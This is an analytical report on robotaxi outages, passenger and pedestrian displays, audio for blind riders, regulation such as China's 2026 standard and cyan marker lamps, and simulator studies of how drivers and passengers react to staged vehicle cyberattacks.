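The participants' rankings are more informative because everyone had tried all three versions. Thirty-two of the 36 found the ride with both buttons and explanations the least uncomfortable. Between the two rides without explanations, 24 preferred the one with buttons and 12 preferred the one without. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. One of the 12 said that having control without explanations was stressful: "I feel like I HAVE to intervene."

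The order of the rides may have affected these rankings. The best-liked version came last, when people were used to the simulator. On the second ride, Avgousti told them to press the buttons as much as they could. Pressing too often could cause a minor collision, which would put many people off.

Still, the stressed participant's comment applies to real help buttons. A passenger who sees an SOS button beside a promise that staff are coming can't tell whether they need to press it, or whether pressing it would speed anything up. The screen should show when to use the button.

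An override like Intervene would be dangerous in a real robotaxi. During the attack on Fulop's car, it would have let terrified passengers drive at a man standing in front of them. A request that the car can refuse is safer. In Wuhan, passengers could have used a button that asked the car to move slowly to the roadside, if its sensors and brakes still worked. Tesla and Waymo's pull-over controls are made for a moving car, and a passenger whose car has already stopped in the wrong place needs a different control.

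### Waiting at dark traffic lights

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) treats this and the Wuhan outage as the same kind of mass failure, occurring twice in a little under four months. The two differed for passengers because those in San Francisco could see part of the cause through the windscreen.

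The dark traffic lights were only part of the reason for the wait. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that they can go, and that a surge in these requests caused delays. An industry insider cited by FintecDaily instead described the stops as a safety fallback that local rules require. Waymo's account deserves more weight because the company can see the requests its cars sent, though both accounts could be true, for different cars.

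If Waymo is right, a passenger could see that the traffic light was out, but not that the car was in a queue for an answer from a human. "Traffic lights are out. Waiting for our staff to confirm that it's clear" would explain the delay. The display could also show how long the car had been waiting, so a passenger near the kerb could decide whether to walk.

### What China's new safety standard requires

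China issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems on 30 July 2026. The standard will take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking.

The ministry responsible for the standard began work on it in 2025, before the outage. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) reports that public comment on a 62-page draft closed on 13 April, two weeks after the cars stopped. The regulators' direct response to the outage was to suspend new Level 4 permits, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

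The standard addresses the suspected cause. According to 凤凰网科技's description of the near-final June text, a car must respond reasonably using its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, and can't leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance, so it probably still includes this rule.

The standard requires a system to respond by itself and to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. Such a driver would pull off the road if the car could still move, a point Zhu also made about Wuhan. A car that stops in a middle lane has, in a sense, responded by itself, but it may not have responded reasonably.

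The requirements about informing people mostly cover normal use. The ministry's notice, reprinted as Zhitong Finance's *The mandatory national standard “Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), requires the car to signal clearly when the system is ready, active or switching off. Manufacturers must also explain the system's capabilities, limits and control strategies through manuals, websites and displays in the vehicle. The notice doesn't mention a message for passengers when the remote connection fails, an expected wait or a way to reach a person. The full standard may contain more detail, but judging by the notice, a car could comply without giving passengers any of this information.

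Other Chinese rules cover some of the gap. The unofficial legal guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists a Shanghai measure, in effect since 30 October, that requires operators to send staff to an immobilised driverless test or demonstration vehicle within 15 minutes. A screen could show passengers this deadline, although staff may take much longer to arrive. A draft revision of the national road traffic law would require manufacturers to supply emergency instructions and videos, and to train a vehicle's owners and managers, a group that does not include robotaxi passengers.

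Apollo Go resumed service in parts of Wuhan's suburbs in August, and FintecDaily reports that its updated terms list network failures, power cuts and hacking among the known risks that users accept by ordering a ride. Passengers who read the terms learn that the car might strand them, but they also need instructions on the screen when it does.

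## How can people who cannot see the cabin screen be informed?

People outside the car, such as pedestrians, mainly need to know what it is about to do. Blind and low-vision passengers need much the same information as other passengers, but through sound or touch.

### Messages on the outside of the car

A pedestrian who meets a human driver can look for eye contact or a wave. Designers of external displays try to replace these cues with lights, symbols or text.

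| What the display communicates | Example | What the pedestrian still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Driving mode | Turquoise lamps while software drives | Whether the car will stop |
| Detection | Animated eyes that turn towards a person | Whether the car will give way |
| Intention | Front lights that come on during braking | Why the car is slowing |
| Yielding | A bar of light that sweeps while the car gives way | Whom the car is giving way to |
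| Permission | "Walk" | Whether other traffic will stop |

Some designs use one signal to tell pedestrians both that the car has noticed them and that it is safe to cross, although a car can detect someone and keep driving. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 20 pedestrians and a real automated car in which one of the displays, a pair of animated eyes, gave both messages by looking at the pedestrian.

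The most important distinction is between "I am stopping", which describes the car's own plan, and "you may cross", which is a claim about the whole road. The car's software controls only the plan. Suppose a robotaxi stops at a crossing on a street with two lanes in the same direction, and its display reads "Walk". A pedestrian steps past the bonnet into the path of a car in the other lane. The robotaxi did nothing wrong by stopping, but "Walk" was wrong because the other lane wasn't clear. "Stopping" would have been true throughout.

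Bazilinskyy and others had about 2,000 people judge 28 designs. Participants found text that addressed the pedestrian directly the clearest, but this wording raised concerns about liability.

### Messages to other drivers

Drivers have a similar problem at a junction with broken traffic lights, where someone turning left must judge whether an oncoming car will give way. In *Investigating HMIs to Foster Communications between Conventional Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles*, Avetisyan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) recruited 50 people to drive through this situation in virtual reality. Six dropped out because of motion sickness or problems with the eye tracker.

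The other 44 each drove three times. On one drive they got no message, on another they saw one on a display on the front of the autonomous vehicle, and on the remaining drive they saw the same message on their own windscreen. The message told them that the lights were out and whether to go or yield. On every drive they met one autonomous vehicle that yielded and one that didn't.

Messages on the windscreen and on an external display both significantly improved situation awareness and trust compared with no message. In their summary, Avetisyan and colleagues say the windscreen message produced better awareness and trust than the external display, but neither difference was significant. The awareness questions included whether the lights were faulty and who had right of way, and both messages had just given people those answers.

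The windscreen message did have an advantage in mental workload. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and among the 38 people with usable eye data, they widened significantly less with the windscreen message than with the external display or no message. A bright panel close to the eyes could also shrink the pupils, although the researchers argue that measuring the change in pupil size over time removes most effects of lighting.

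Participants approached the junction more slowly without a message. Avetisyan and colleagues treat the faster approach with a message as a sign of confidence, but a careful driver should arguably slow down at broken traffic lights.

People also found it clear that the windscreen message was for them, whereas the external one could have been for someone else. The drawback is that the other car needs equipment to receive and show it, which an old hatchback won't have. (An attacker could falsify either kind of message, which is a separate problem.)

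### Scoring a design

*Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon, 2026) proposes a scorecard for comparing external displays. The scorecard has 223 questions in seven categories, each worth up to 10 points.

One of their examples is a text display on the front bumper that reads "Walk" when the car is yielding and "Don't Walk" otherwise. For standardisation, the method adds up penalty points for the features that manufacturers would have to agree on:

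- the font, spacing, colour and size of the text (4 points)
- the conditions that change the text, which are the decision to yield and the distance to the stopping point (2)
- the colour and thickness of the frame (2)
- the colour of the background (1)
- the ability to switch on and off (1)
- having a second message (1)

The total is 11, so the score is (31 − 11) ÷ 27 × 10 = 7.41, where 27 is the number of questions in the category and 31 is a baseline that gives a car with no display exactly 10. The method still leaves room for judgement. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon count one more point for colour in their written description than in their table, which would lower the score to 7.04.

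| Category | No display | Text display |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | 10.00 | 7.41 |
| Cost | 10.00 | 8.56 |
| Accessibility | 3.56 | 6.30 |
| Ease of understanding | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Range of messages | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Position | 10.00 | 6.67 |
| Readability | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Total out of 70 | 35.21 | 32.37 |

Having no display ranked first, ahead of the text, front brake lights (31.84), a smile on the bumper (31.53) and a sweeping bar of light (29.00).

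The totals are hard to trust because the method counts missing data as zero. People responded to the text as intended 76% of the time, which would score 7.6 out of 10. But the method divides that score by eight because it covers only adult pedestrians, and there are no figures for children, older people, cyclists or drivers. A car without a display gets zero for readability, even though people can see it moving.

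The ranking also depends on the weights. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon weighted the categories equally but want users to be able to change the weights. If a city ignored cost and standardisation and weighted the other five categories equally, the text display would win by 22.96 to 21.28. The scorecard is more useful for identifying what nobody has tested than for picking a winner.

### Do people need external displays?

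Sceptics think pedestrians already get the information they need from a car's movement. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon cite research in which people decided when to cross mainly from a car's speed, distance and motion. They also cite Moore and others, who argue that removing the driver leaves no social gap to fill. Displays have shortened crossings by about a second, which may not justify fitting one to every car.

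Supporters of displays can point to an experiment by de Clercq and others in which people in virtual reality held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. After nine encounters, they responded as intended 65% of the time without a display and 74% to 79% of the time with one. Nearly all preferred having a display.

In an eye-tracking study by Guo and others, 90% of participants called the display important or very important to their decision, while the car's movement influenced only about 12%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because participants watched 29 clips of the same car, and the obvious difference between clips was the display, which would naturally draw their attention.

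De Winter and Dodou reviewed the arguments for and against external displays and reached no final conclusion. The car's movement has to take priority over any display, because no message can make it safe to step in front of a car that isn't braking. A display probably helps most when the car is barely moving or stationary, such as when a robotaxi is stopped at a crossing and might set off. Comparing the same display on approaching and stationary cars would test this.

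### When a message misleads

If a display is nearly always right, pedestrians may stop checking whether the car is slowing. They may also fail to notice their own mistakes. Gui and colleagues note that people in video experiments have reported high confidence in wrong crossing decisions, including some that ended in a collision.

Several people can read a message on a car's bumper at once, and each may assume it is meant for them. When a car shows "Walk" to a woman on the left pavement, the message is also visible to a man on the right pavement and a cyclist behind him, and the car may not have detected all three. To show who the message is for, the car would need a symbol or direction that everyone understands. The message could instead go to the intended person's own device, but only if they carry one.

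Incompatible designs make this worse, because a pedestrian who has learned one company's code may misread another's. In Gui and colleagues' test, a green strip signaled that pedestrians should cross, but someone who had never seen it could think it meant the car was about to move. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon advise against red and green for this reason. They also point out that a smile means different things in different places, and that the sweeping light bar comes from a 1982 American television series.

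### Turquoise lamps

Automated-driving marker lamps, the external displays closest to official approval, are much simpler and show only that software is driving. In October 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed common rules for them. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, the lamps would be optional, but any that carmakers fitted would have to be cyan, at least 15 inches above the ground and no brighter than parking lights. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Otomobillere yeni aydınlatma rengi* adds that each car would have four to eight lamps around it, which would shine steadily and switch on and off together.

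The turquoise lamps would come on only while nobody in the car has to watch the road. A pedestrian could therefore use them to tell a driverless Tesla Model Y from an identical one that its owner is supervising. But they could infer little from not seeing turquoise, because a driverless car might not have the lamps.

Rzeczpospolita's *Komputer za kierownicą?* points out that a turquoise light doesn't mean the driver's seat is empty. A Level 3 car would show the same colour with a driver on board, so a firefighter who needs a car moved would still have to look inside.

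Mercedes-Benz has had permission since December 2023 to use turquoise lamps that signal automated driving, on test cars in California and on production cars in Nevada from the 2026 model year. Electrek's *If you see a Mercedes EQS with turquoise lights, it's driving itself* (2023) explains that the lamps let police see when a driver may legally look away from the road. Germany has also approved tests until July 2028, according to Interia's *Rewolucja w oświetleniu aut. Nowy kolor oficjalnie dopuszczony przepisami*. However, UA.News' *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for autonomous vehicles*, which relays a report by The Verge, says that Mercedes later abandoned the idea in favour of a "Level 2++" system. Drivers must supervise such a system, so it would not qualify for the lamps under NHTSA's proposal.

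International rules are also unfinished. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a June draft from a group of vehicle-lighting experts, would require front and rear lamps. A later working draft listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, applies only if a manufacturer fits the lamps, and tentatively lets countries ban them. A September submission, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), lists public acceptance, traffic enforcement and clear passage for emergency vehicles as reasons for the lamps, but not helping pedestrians decide when to cross.

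Regulators have gone further with signals that people already know. Countries that apply the UN lighting rules voted to allow cars to project patterns on the road while reversing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48* (2026) lists a proposal to allow the same for turn signals. These signals show what a car is about to do, whether a person or software is driving.

None of these lights helps a blind pedestrian. Avetisyan and colleagues cite a study by Bai and others in which people preferred a chime and a picture of a pedestrian together to either one alone. But at a busy junction, a blind person might hear several chimes and not know which cars had stopped.

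### How much should a car say aloud?

Blind passengers often rely on human drivers to describe their surroundings, but a robotaxi has no driver. Those interviewed by Brewer and Kameswaran liked Uber and Lyft drivers to mention landmarks along the way and doors or obstacles at the destination, and would ask if the driver didn't.

Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, tested how much auditory information a car should provide. They recruited 35 people online, 12 of whom had visual impairments, including three who were blind. Each participant experienced three six-minute videos of the same ride in a fully autonomous vehicle, each with a different amount of sound.

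| Level | What people heard | Trust (1–5) | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Sounds at the start and end | 3.10 | 16.49 |
| Medium | Also sounds for manoeuvres and crossing pedestrians, and spoken news of the route and delays | 3.97 | 19.69 |
| High | Also sights on the way and a description of the destination | 3.94 | 21.37 |

Trust was significantly higher at the medium and high levels than at the low level. Awareness differed overall, but no two levels differed significantly after statistical correction. The questionnaire is also sensitive to how much information people receive, so part of the increase resulted from its design.

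Visually impaired participants found the medium level much more practical than the low level, and the high level slightly less practical than the medium. Colley and colleagues conclude that the medium level gave people enough information. That is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow, because the high level added new topics, such as statues, as well as more words. The low level was also very sparse. The researchers say it included warnings, but they list the sound for crossing pedestrians under the medium level.

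Individual comments suggest that no fixed level of detail would suit everyone. One visually impaired participant wanted to switch off the sightseeing information. A blind participant valued the description of the destination and wanted more information, such as the car's speed and how far along the journey was. As with a screen, the car could announce unexpected events and route changes by default and give the rest on request.

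Higher trust is also harder to interpret when passengers are blind, because they can't check an announcement against the road and depend entirely on it being faithful.

### What sound and touch can carry

| Part of a visual explanation | As sound | By touch |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a stop | Well, in a short sentence | Only with a code that people have learned |
| Next manoeuvre | Well, as a chime or "turning left" | Well, as a vibration on one side |
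| A single hazard | Well, as speech or a sound from its direction | Direction only |
| All detected objects | Poorly | Poorly |
| Exact planned path | Poorly | Poorly |
| Attention heatmap | Not usefully | Not usefully |

The spoken message "Waiting for a cyclist from the left" tells a blind passenger nearly everything that a screen could show about why the car is waiting at a green light. A live view of a busy street is harder to put into speech. A sighted passenger can take in a dozen shapes at a glance and ignore most of them, but a spoken description has to list them one at a time, and some will have moved before it finishes. Sound can indicate where a few objects are. Colley and colleagues cite work by Schoop and others, who made cyclists more aware of nearby vehicles by using direction, tempo, pitch and timbre to convey each vehicle's location, distance and type.

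Screens can still inform many of these passengers. About 80% of legally blind people in the United States have some useful vision, according to a source that Colley and colleagues cite, so large text and strong contrast can help. The study's dashboard had both, and one of the researchers, who has a visual disability, checked the prototypes. Visually impaired participants still rated the dashboard lower than sighted participants did (3.58 versus 4.30 out of 5).

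Waymo's Ojai has Braille and is compatible with screen readers, according to a company description reported by Fox News. A screen reader turns on-screen text into speech, so it could read out the reason for a stop if the car displays it as text, but it can convey little about coloured shapes.

Braille suits information that doesn't change, such as the label on a help button or the car's number, which a stranded passenger may have to give to a support agent. Instructions that change need to be spoken, with a button to repeat them, because a passenger who misses a sentence can't look back at it. After a breakdown, a passenger who can't see the road needs to know that they can get out, which door faces the pavement, and what is outside that door.

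## How do people react when a car is hacked?

People in a hacked car may get no clear sign that anyone has tampered with it. They might hear a siren with no ambulance in sight, see warning lights flash on the dashboard, or be in a taxi that turns off its usual route. Researchers have staged events like these to see whether people notice them, what they think is happening and what they do. Documented attacks on cars in everyday traffic are rare, so most of the evidence comes from these experiments, nearly all of which used simulators.

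### Fifty drivers on a real road

In *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, 50 people drove a medium-heavy truck on a real road, and the researchers staged an attack on the instrument cluster at the same point in each drive. One group knew nothing about a possible attack, another had been warned that one might happen, and a third had received the same warning plus a basic procedure for responding.

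On average, drivers took 30.29 seconds to react without information, 16.12 seconds with the warning, and 7.53 seconds with the warning and the procedure. A thesis on the same experiment, *Factors influencing driver response toward an instrument cluster cyberattack*, gives separate results for ordinary drivers and professionals such as truck drivers, bus drivers and firefighters.

| | Ordinary drivers | Professional drivers |
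|---|---|---|
| Stopped, with no information | 9% | 83% |
| Stopped, with warning and procedure | 100% | 100% |
| Distance driven during the attack, with no information | 828 m | 520 m |
| Distance driven during the attack, with warning and procedure | 224 m | 254 m |

Judging by the group sizes, the percentages for uninformed drivers represent 1 of 11 ordinary drivers and 5 of 6 professionals. The groups are too small for the exact rates to be reliable, but the gap is wide. Professionals may be used to stopping when something in a work vehicle looks wrong.

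The best-prepared group reacted 23 seconds faster. The warning accounted for about 14 of those seconds and the procedure for the other 9, so the researchers' conclusion that awareness alone is not enough may understate the warning's effect.

The perfect stop rate shows that people can follow a procedure they have just received. An owner who read it in a manual two years ago might not remember it. The experiment also didn't test an ordinary fault that affected the instruments, so it can't show whether prepared drivers would stop too readily for something harmless.

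### Ten minutes of training

At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, tested 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 in a simulated car that they drove themselves. After a normal drive, everyone experienced three attacks in the same order:

1. A siren sounded, but there was no emergency vehicle nearby.
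2. After a beep, the check-engine and airbag lights flashed on and off.
3. The car moved back and forth between lanes by itself.

The researchers divided the drivers into four groups of eight, which received training, warnings, both or neither. The training consisted of 12 slides and took 10 to 15 minutes. It covered real incidents and how to respond, and included test questions, such as what drivers would do if the car changed lanes by itself.

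The warnings combined a dashboard symbol with a recorded voice. For the siren and the flashing lights, the voice said, "Your comfort and convenience might be impacted. Distraction might be caused." When the car changed lanes, the voice said, "Your safety is compromised. Slow down and prepare to pull over."

The table shows how much the average speed fell, in miles per hour, after each attack. Each column covers two of the four groups, so drivers with both training and warnings appear in two columns.

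| Attack | No training | Training | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren | 7.6 | 12.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Flashing lights | 0.9 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Lane changes | 9.8 | 14.7 | 9.4 | 15.4 |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Training affected how drivers responded to the flashing lights, and the warning affected how they responded to the lane changes. Untrained drivers hardly slowed down for the lights. The published statistics imply that the lane-change analysis included only 22 of the 32 drivers.

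The wording probably explains much of the difference between the warnings. "Slow down and prepare to pull over" is an instruction, while the other message is only a prediction that the driver may be distracted. Neither spoken message mentioned an attack. The warnings also came too late, about 5 seconds after the start of events that lasted only 2 to 4 seconds.

*How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (Parker, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analysed videos of the same 32 drivers. Its estimates imply that the odds of pulling over were about 7 times higher with training alone and about 50 times higher with training and warnings, though the second figure could plausibly be anything from 6 to 475. Warnings alone made no significant difference, as drivers looked at them but didn't necessarily act.

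Trained drivers also checked their mirrors and changed their grip on the wheel less often. They did so 4.6 times on average after the siren, compared with 8.3 times for untrained drivers, and 1.8 times after the lane changes, compared with 5.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that training made drivers slow down at once without looking around, which would be dangerous in heavy traffic. But trained drivers probably had less time to check anything, because parking the car ended the drive for most people who pulled over, and this may explain the difference instead.

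Drivers seem to have taken the siren for a real one. Many looked in the rear-view mirror, presumably for an ambulance. Some pulled over, waited for the siren to stop, drove on, and pulled over again when it restarted. Drivers should pull over for a real siren, so this response doesn't show that anyone suspected an attack. The researchers recorded what drivers did but not what they thought was causing the siren.

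The drives also took place straight after the training, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. A more recent Old Dominion University thesis, Petkac (2026), *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, improved on one part of the design by giving the comparison group a placebo programme instead of no training. During simulated attacks on an automated car, drivers who had the real training looked at relevant information more often and controlled the car more steadily. This makes it less likely that training works only because people feel prepared.

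### A ransom note during an overtaking manoeuvre

When a car drives itself, the driver must also decide whether to take over, which may be more dangerous than doing nothing. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, tested this at Coventry University with 37 people in a simulated Level 3 car. The drivers did a word-search puzzle on paper while the car drove along a motorway.

On one drive, the turn signals failed to come on as the car overtook another vehicle, and the car gave no warning of the fault. On another, a ransom message appeared on the centre screen at the start of the manoeuvre, addressing the driver by name and demanding £200 in bitcoin to protect their personal data. Drivers could restore the normal screen by tapping a button to pay after the trip. The car drove properly throughout and never prompted anyone to take over.

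Six people took over after the turn signals failed and nine after the ransom message, but the difference was not significant. Only one of the six said they had noticed the missing signals. Nobody took over during the same manoeuvre on a drive without a failure, so unease about the manoeuvre alone may not explain why the other five did. Perhaps some of them sensed that something was missing but couldn't say what.

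The ransom message disrupted the puzzle more than the turn signal failure did, with 24 people returning to it afterwards compared with 32. *Investigating drivers’ responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* (Ban and Jeon, 2025) cites another paper by the Coventry team in which some drivers looked at the ransom message for more than 12 seconds. At 60 mph, a car travels about 320 metres in 12 seconds.

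One driver took over and crashed about four seconds after seeing the message. Others who took over turned the wheel more unevenly than the automated system did. But people generally steer less smoothly than software, and the experiment didn't have drivers overtake manually without a failure, so it can't show that the message itself made anyone drive worse. Although the crash is a single case, it shows how an attack could cause an accident without interfering with the steering.

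Leaving the car in control turned out to be the safer choice, but the drivers could not have known that, because the steering might have been hacked along with the screen.

### How drivers interpreted the message

Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022), in *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers’ Trust and Attitudes*, asked the same drivers whether they had noticed anything abnormal. Some said they had been hacked. Others described a screen glitch or a spam message, which are much less alarming.

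Those who recognised an attack were often unsure how far it went. One asked, "Is it the tablet or the automated driving system that is hacked?" Another worried that the system might resist if they tried to take back control. A few had a theory that made the problem seem manageable. One driver believed that hacking happens only when someone taps a link, so they didn't tap anything. Another considered the attack the carmaker's problem.

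Most concerns were about the driving, and fewer were about personal data. After the message, some people paid more attention to the road, while others briefly prioritized the message over the car. Payre and colleagues grouped the answers into themes without counting how many drivers held each view, so it is unclear how common it was to mistake the attack for a glitch. Several drivers said the attack hadn't felt real because they were in a simulator, which may be why some ignored it.

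Few people seem to have been tempted to pay. When the team asked whether they had considered it, people under 33 averaged 2.53 on a five-point scale and older people averaged 1.11. Younger drivers may be more used to paying through a screen or care more about losing their data.

In *Under pressure*, 73% of drivers left the car in control after the ransom message. Payre and colleagues argue from this that drivers see the car's connections and its driving as separate. The drivers' comments only partly support this. Some reasoned that a ransom demand needn't affect the driving, but those who wondered which system was hacked hadn't separated the two. Others may have left the car in control because they were busy reading.

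The effect on trust is also uncertain. Drivers' trust ratings for each drive did not differ significantly between the normal drive, the missing signals and the ransom message (p = 0.418). *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (Payre, 2022) nevertheless reports that trust fell after both failures, and fell further after the ransom message. Drivers who took over reported less trust than those who didn't, but they may have trusted the car less from the start.

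### Attacks on the car and on the road

Aliebrahimi, at Colorado State University, put 20 people in a simulated Level 2 car for *Evaluating factors that impact situation awareness and takeover responses during cyberattacks*. Each person experienced four attacks, two on the car and two on road infrastructure.

Most participants noticed the attacks, but only about half took over, and during one attack nobody did. People were more likely to act when they could recognise the danger, for example when the car failed to stop at a stop sign or a traffic light, or when something obscured their view. A driver can see that the car is running a red light without knowing anything about hacking, but attacks with less familiar consequences are harder to recognise.

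Whether the other half were wrong not to take over depends on the attack. Ignoring an odd message may be harmless, but failing to react when the car misses a stop sign is not. The overall takeover rate combines both kinds of attack.

People who knew more cybersecurity terms also had better situation awareness. Aliebrahimi suggests that increasing people's knowledge could improve their awareness, but the study didn't test this by teaching participants. It compared people who already differed, using a survey they completed after the attacks. People who felt protected against cybercrime also had better situation awareness, which knowledge doesn't easily explain. With 20 participants and several comparisons, some of these links may be due to chance.

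Explanations on a display might help drivers who don't recognise the danger themselves. Li, Gao and colleagues at Penn State University tested this in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, using attacks that manipulate what a simulated Level 3 car perceives. They varied the type of attack, the car's reliability and whether drivers received explanations. In their preliminary results, the benefit of explanations appears to depend on the type of attack.

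One plausible reason is that some deceptions make the display visibly contradict the road. If the software misreads a speed-limit sign and displays the wrong limit, an attentive driver can compare it with the sign. But if the software misses a stop sign altogether, the explanation won't mention it, as with any other silent failure.

### When a robotaxi changes its route

Experiments with robotaxi passengers have mostly measured passengers' feelings. Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, gave 50 people three simulated rides through Coventry. One ride was normal. On another, the car changed its route without telling the passenger, which the researchers call a passive attack. On the third, the active attack, the tablet froze and then showed a message demanding payment to resume the trip.

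| Average rating (1–5) | Normal ride | Unannounced route change | Ransom message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Willingness to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Both attacks significantly worsened every rating. (The text and the results table give different test statistics for trust and privacy, but both report p < 0.001.) The ransom message worsened ratings of safety, privacy and willingness to use the service significantly more than the route change did, but not ratings of trust or perceived risk.

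The unexplained route change lowered perceived safety by 1.14 points, compared with 1.49 for the ransom message, so most of the drop occurred even without a threatening message.

It is doubtful, though, that passengers were reacting to the hacking itself when the route changed. An unexplained detour around roadworks would have looked the same, and the experiment didn't include one for comparison. Passengers became less confident about privacy, which suggests that some did suspect an intruder. But the order of the rides varied, so some passengers had already seen the ransom message when their route changed, which gave them good reason to be suspicious.

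The tablet had an SOS function, but Alam and colleagues analysed only questionnaires, so their results can't show whether a worried passenger would call for help, try to get out or sit still. Four-fifths of the participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, and 62% were in their twenties. Less educated or older passengers might be slower to recognise a ransom demand, or more frightened by it.

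Trust may take time to recover. Ban and Jeon cite a 2024 experiment by Lim and others with a simulated Level 3 car, in which trust was still lower after a later drive without any attack.

### False messages at Level 4

In an experiment at Virginia Tech, Ban and Jeon tested how people respond when a car drives properly but its screen shows false information. Forty-five people aged 20 to 35 sat in a simulated Level 4 car. One group had nothing to do, another typed on a laptop, and a third typed while playing a spoken word game. During the experiment, six false messages appeared on the centre screen, each with a beep.

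Three of the messages did not concern safety. One announced a 45-minute delay and another showed the name of a stranger's phone. The other three seemed more serious: an instruction to slow down, a changed destination and a notice that the screen was out of service.

| Activity | Average response time | Awareness of the road (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.79 s | 84 |
| Typing | 4.57 s | 29 |
| Typing and word game | 4.62 s | 30 |

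Typing slowed people's responses and left them knowing much less about the traffic around them. Adding the word game had little further effect on either, although people doing both tasks looked less at the message and more at the laptop.

Everyone pressed the pedal in response to the messages. This was the only response the experiment measured, and it stood for anything from braking to acknowledging the message, so the result doesn't mean that everyone would brake in a real car. Braking on a motorway because the screen shows the wrong phone would be useless and possibly dangerous.

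People responded no faster to the serious messages than to the others. Ban and Jeon suggest that drivers struggle to tell which threats are urgent, but they didn't ask participants whether they could tell. A simpler explanation is that people responded to the beep. The messages were about 25 words long and would take roughly six seconds to read at an ordinary pace, but the average response in every group came sooner than that. The serious messages reportedly took more effort to deal with, but two of the published tables give different averages for the effort those messages took, 33 and about 43.

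### Does it matter whether people suspect a hacker?

None of these experiments compared an attack with an ordinary fault that looked the same. Researchers could show all participants the same flashing lights, tell half that a sensor has failed and the rest that someone has hacked the car, and compare how the two groups drive. Until someone does this, it is hard to say which reactions are specific to hacking.

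Drivers arguably don't need to know why their instruments are unreliable. Stopping somewhere safe is sensible whether the cause is a broken part or an intruder, and the truck drivers who had a procedure did this without diagnosing the problem. The word "hacked" might do harm if it makes people take control of a car that is driving well.

But the cause sometimes changes what a person should do. A driver who believes a fault triggered a message can usually follow the instructions on the screen. If an attacker wrote those instructions, following them could be a mistake. Someone who dismisses a ransom demand as spam may also return to a puzzle when they should be watching the road.

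A procedure for a Level 3 car is therefore harder to write than one for a truck. Taking over instantly is risky, and so is waiting if the attack might reach the steering. Unless the car is already doing something dangerous, a reasonable but untested compromise would be for drivers to ignore the demand, look at the road, put their hands on the wheel and understand the traffic before deciding whether to take over.

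The participants also limit what these studies can show. Wang and colleagues expect older, more experienced drivers to respond even better to training than their participants did, but they tested nobody over 26. Experience may help older drivers, though they may also react more slowly.

Most participants also faced more than one staged failure or attack in a single session, so after the first they had reason to expect another. People in ordinary cars will probably never experience an attack, and those who do won't have been briefed. The uninformed drivers in the truck experiment were closest to that situation. They took half a minute to react on average, and all but one of the ordinary drivers kept driving.

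## How could a car show whether it is secure?

When researchers attacked a truck's instruments, drivers who had heard nothing about hacking took about half a minute to react, so an earlier warning might well have helped them. A car can warn its driver only if its computers have some evidence of tampering. That evidence is rarely conclusive, which limits what a display can accurately show.

### What a car can check

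Manufacturers sign their software with a secret digital key, and the car uses a matching public key to check that nobody has changed the software since. This check detects an update altered on its way to the car, but it doesn't detect tampering that happened before the manufacturer signed the software, or an attacker's own version signed with a stolen key. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets international vehicle rules, and its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) lists the last two attacks among the threats that carmakers must consider.

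The car can also compare its software version with the latest one the manufacturer has released. An up-to-date car has the fixes for known weaknesses, but not for weaknesses that only an attacker has found. An attacker may also block updates or reinstall an older version, and both attacks are on UNECE's list.

Intrusion detection software looks for signs of an attack in the messages between the car's computers. In most cars, these messages travel over a shared network called the CAN bus, which engineers designed for speed and reliability with little concern for security. Sharma, Moylan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Review of the Security of Backward-Compatible Automotive Inter-ECU Communication* that every message reaches every computer and doesn't include the sender's address. A computer therefore can't tell from a message's contents who sent it. Detectors look for indirect clues, such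 as messages that arrive too often or an unusual signal on the wire, but an attacker who imitates normal traffic may escape notice. An empty event log is also weak evidence that the car is secure, because an intruder may have deleted the entries.

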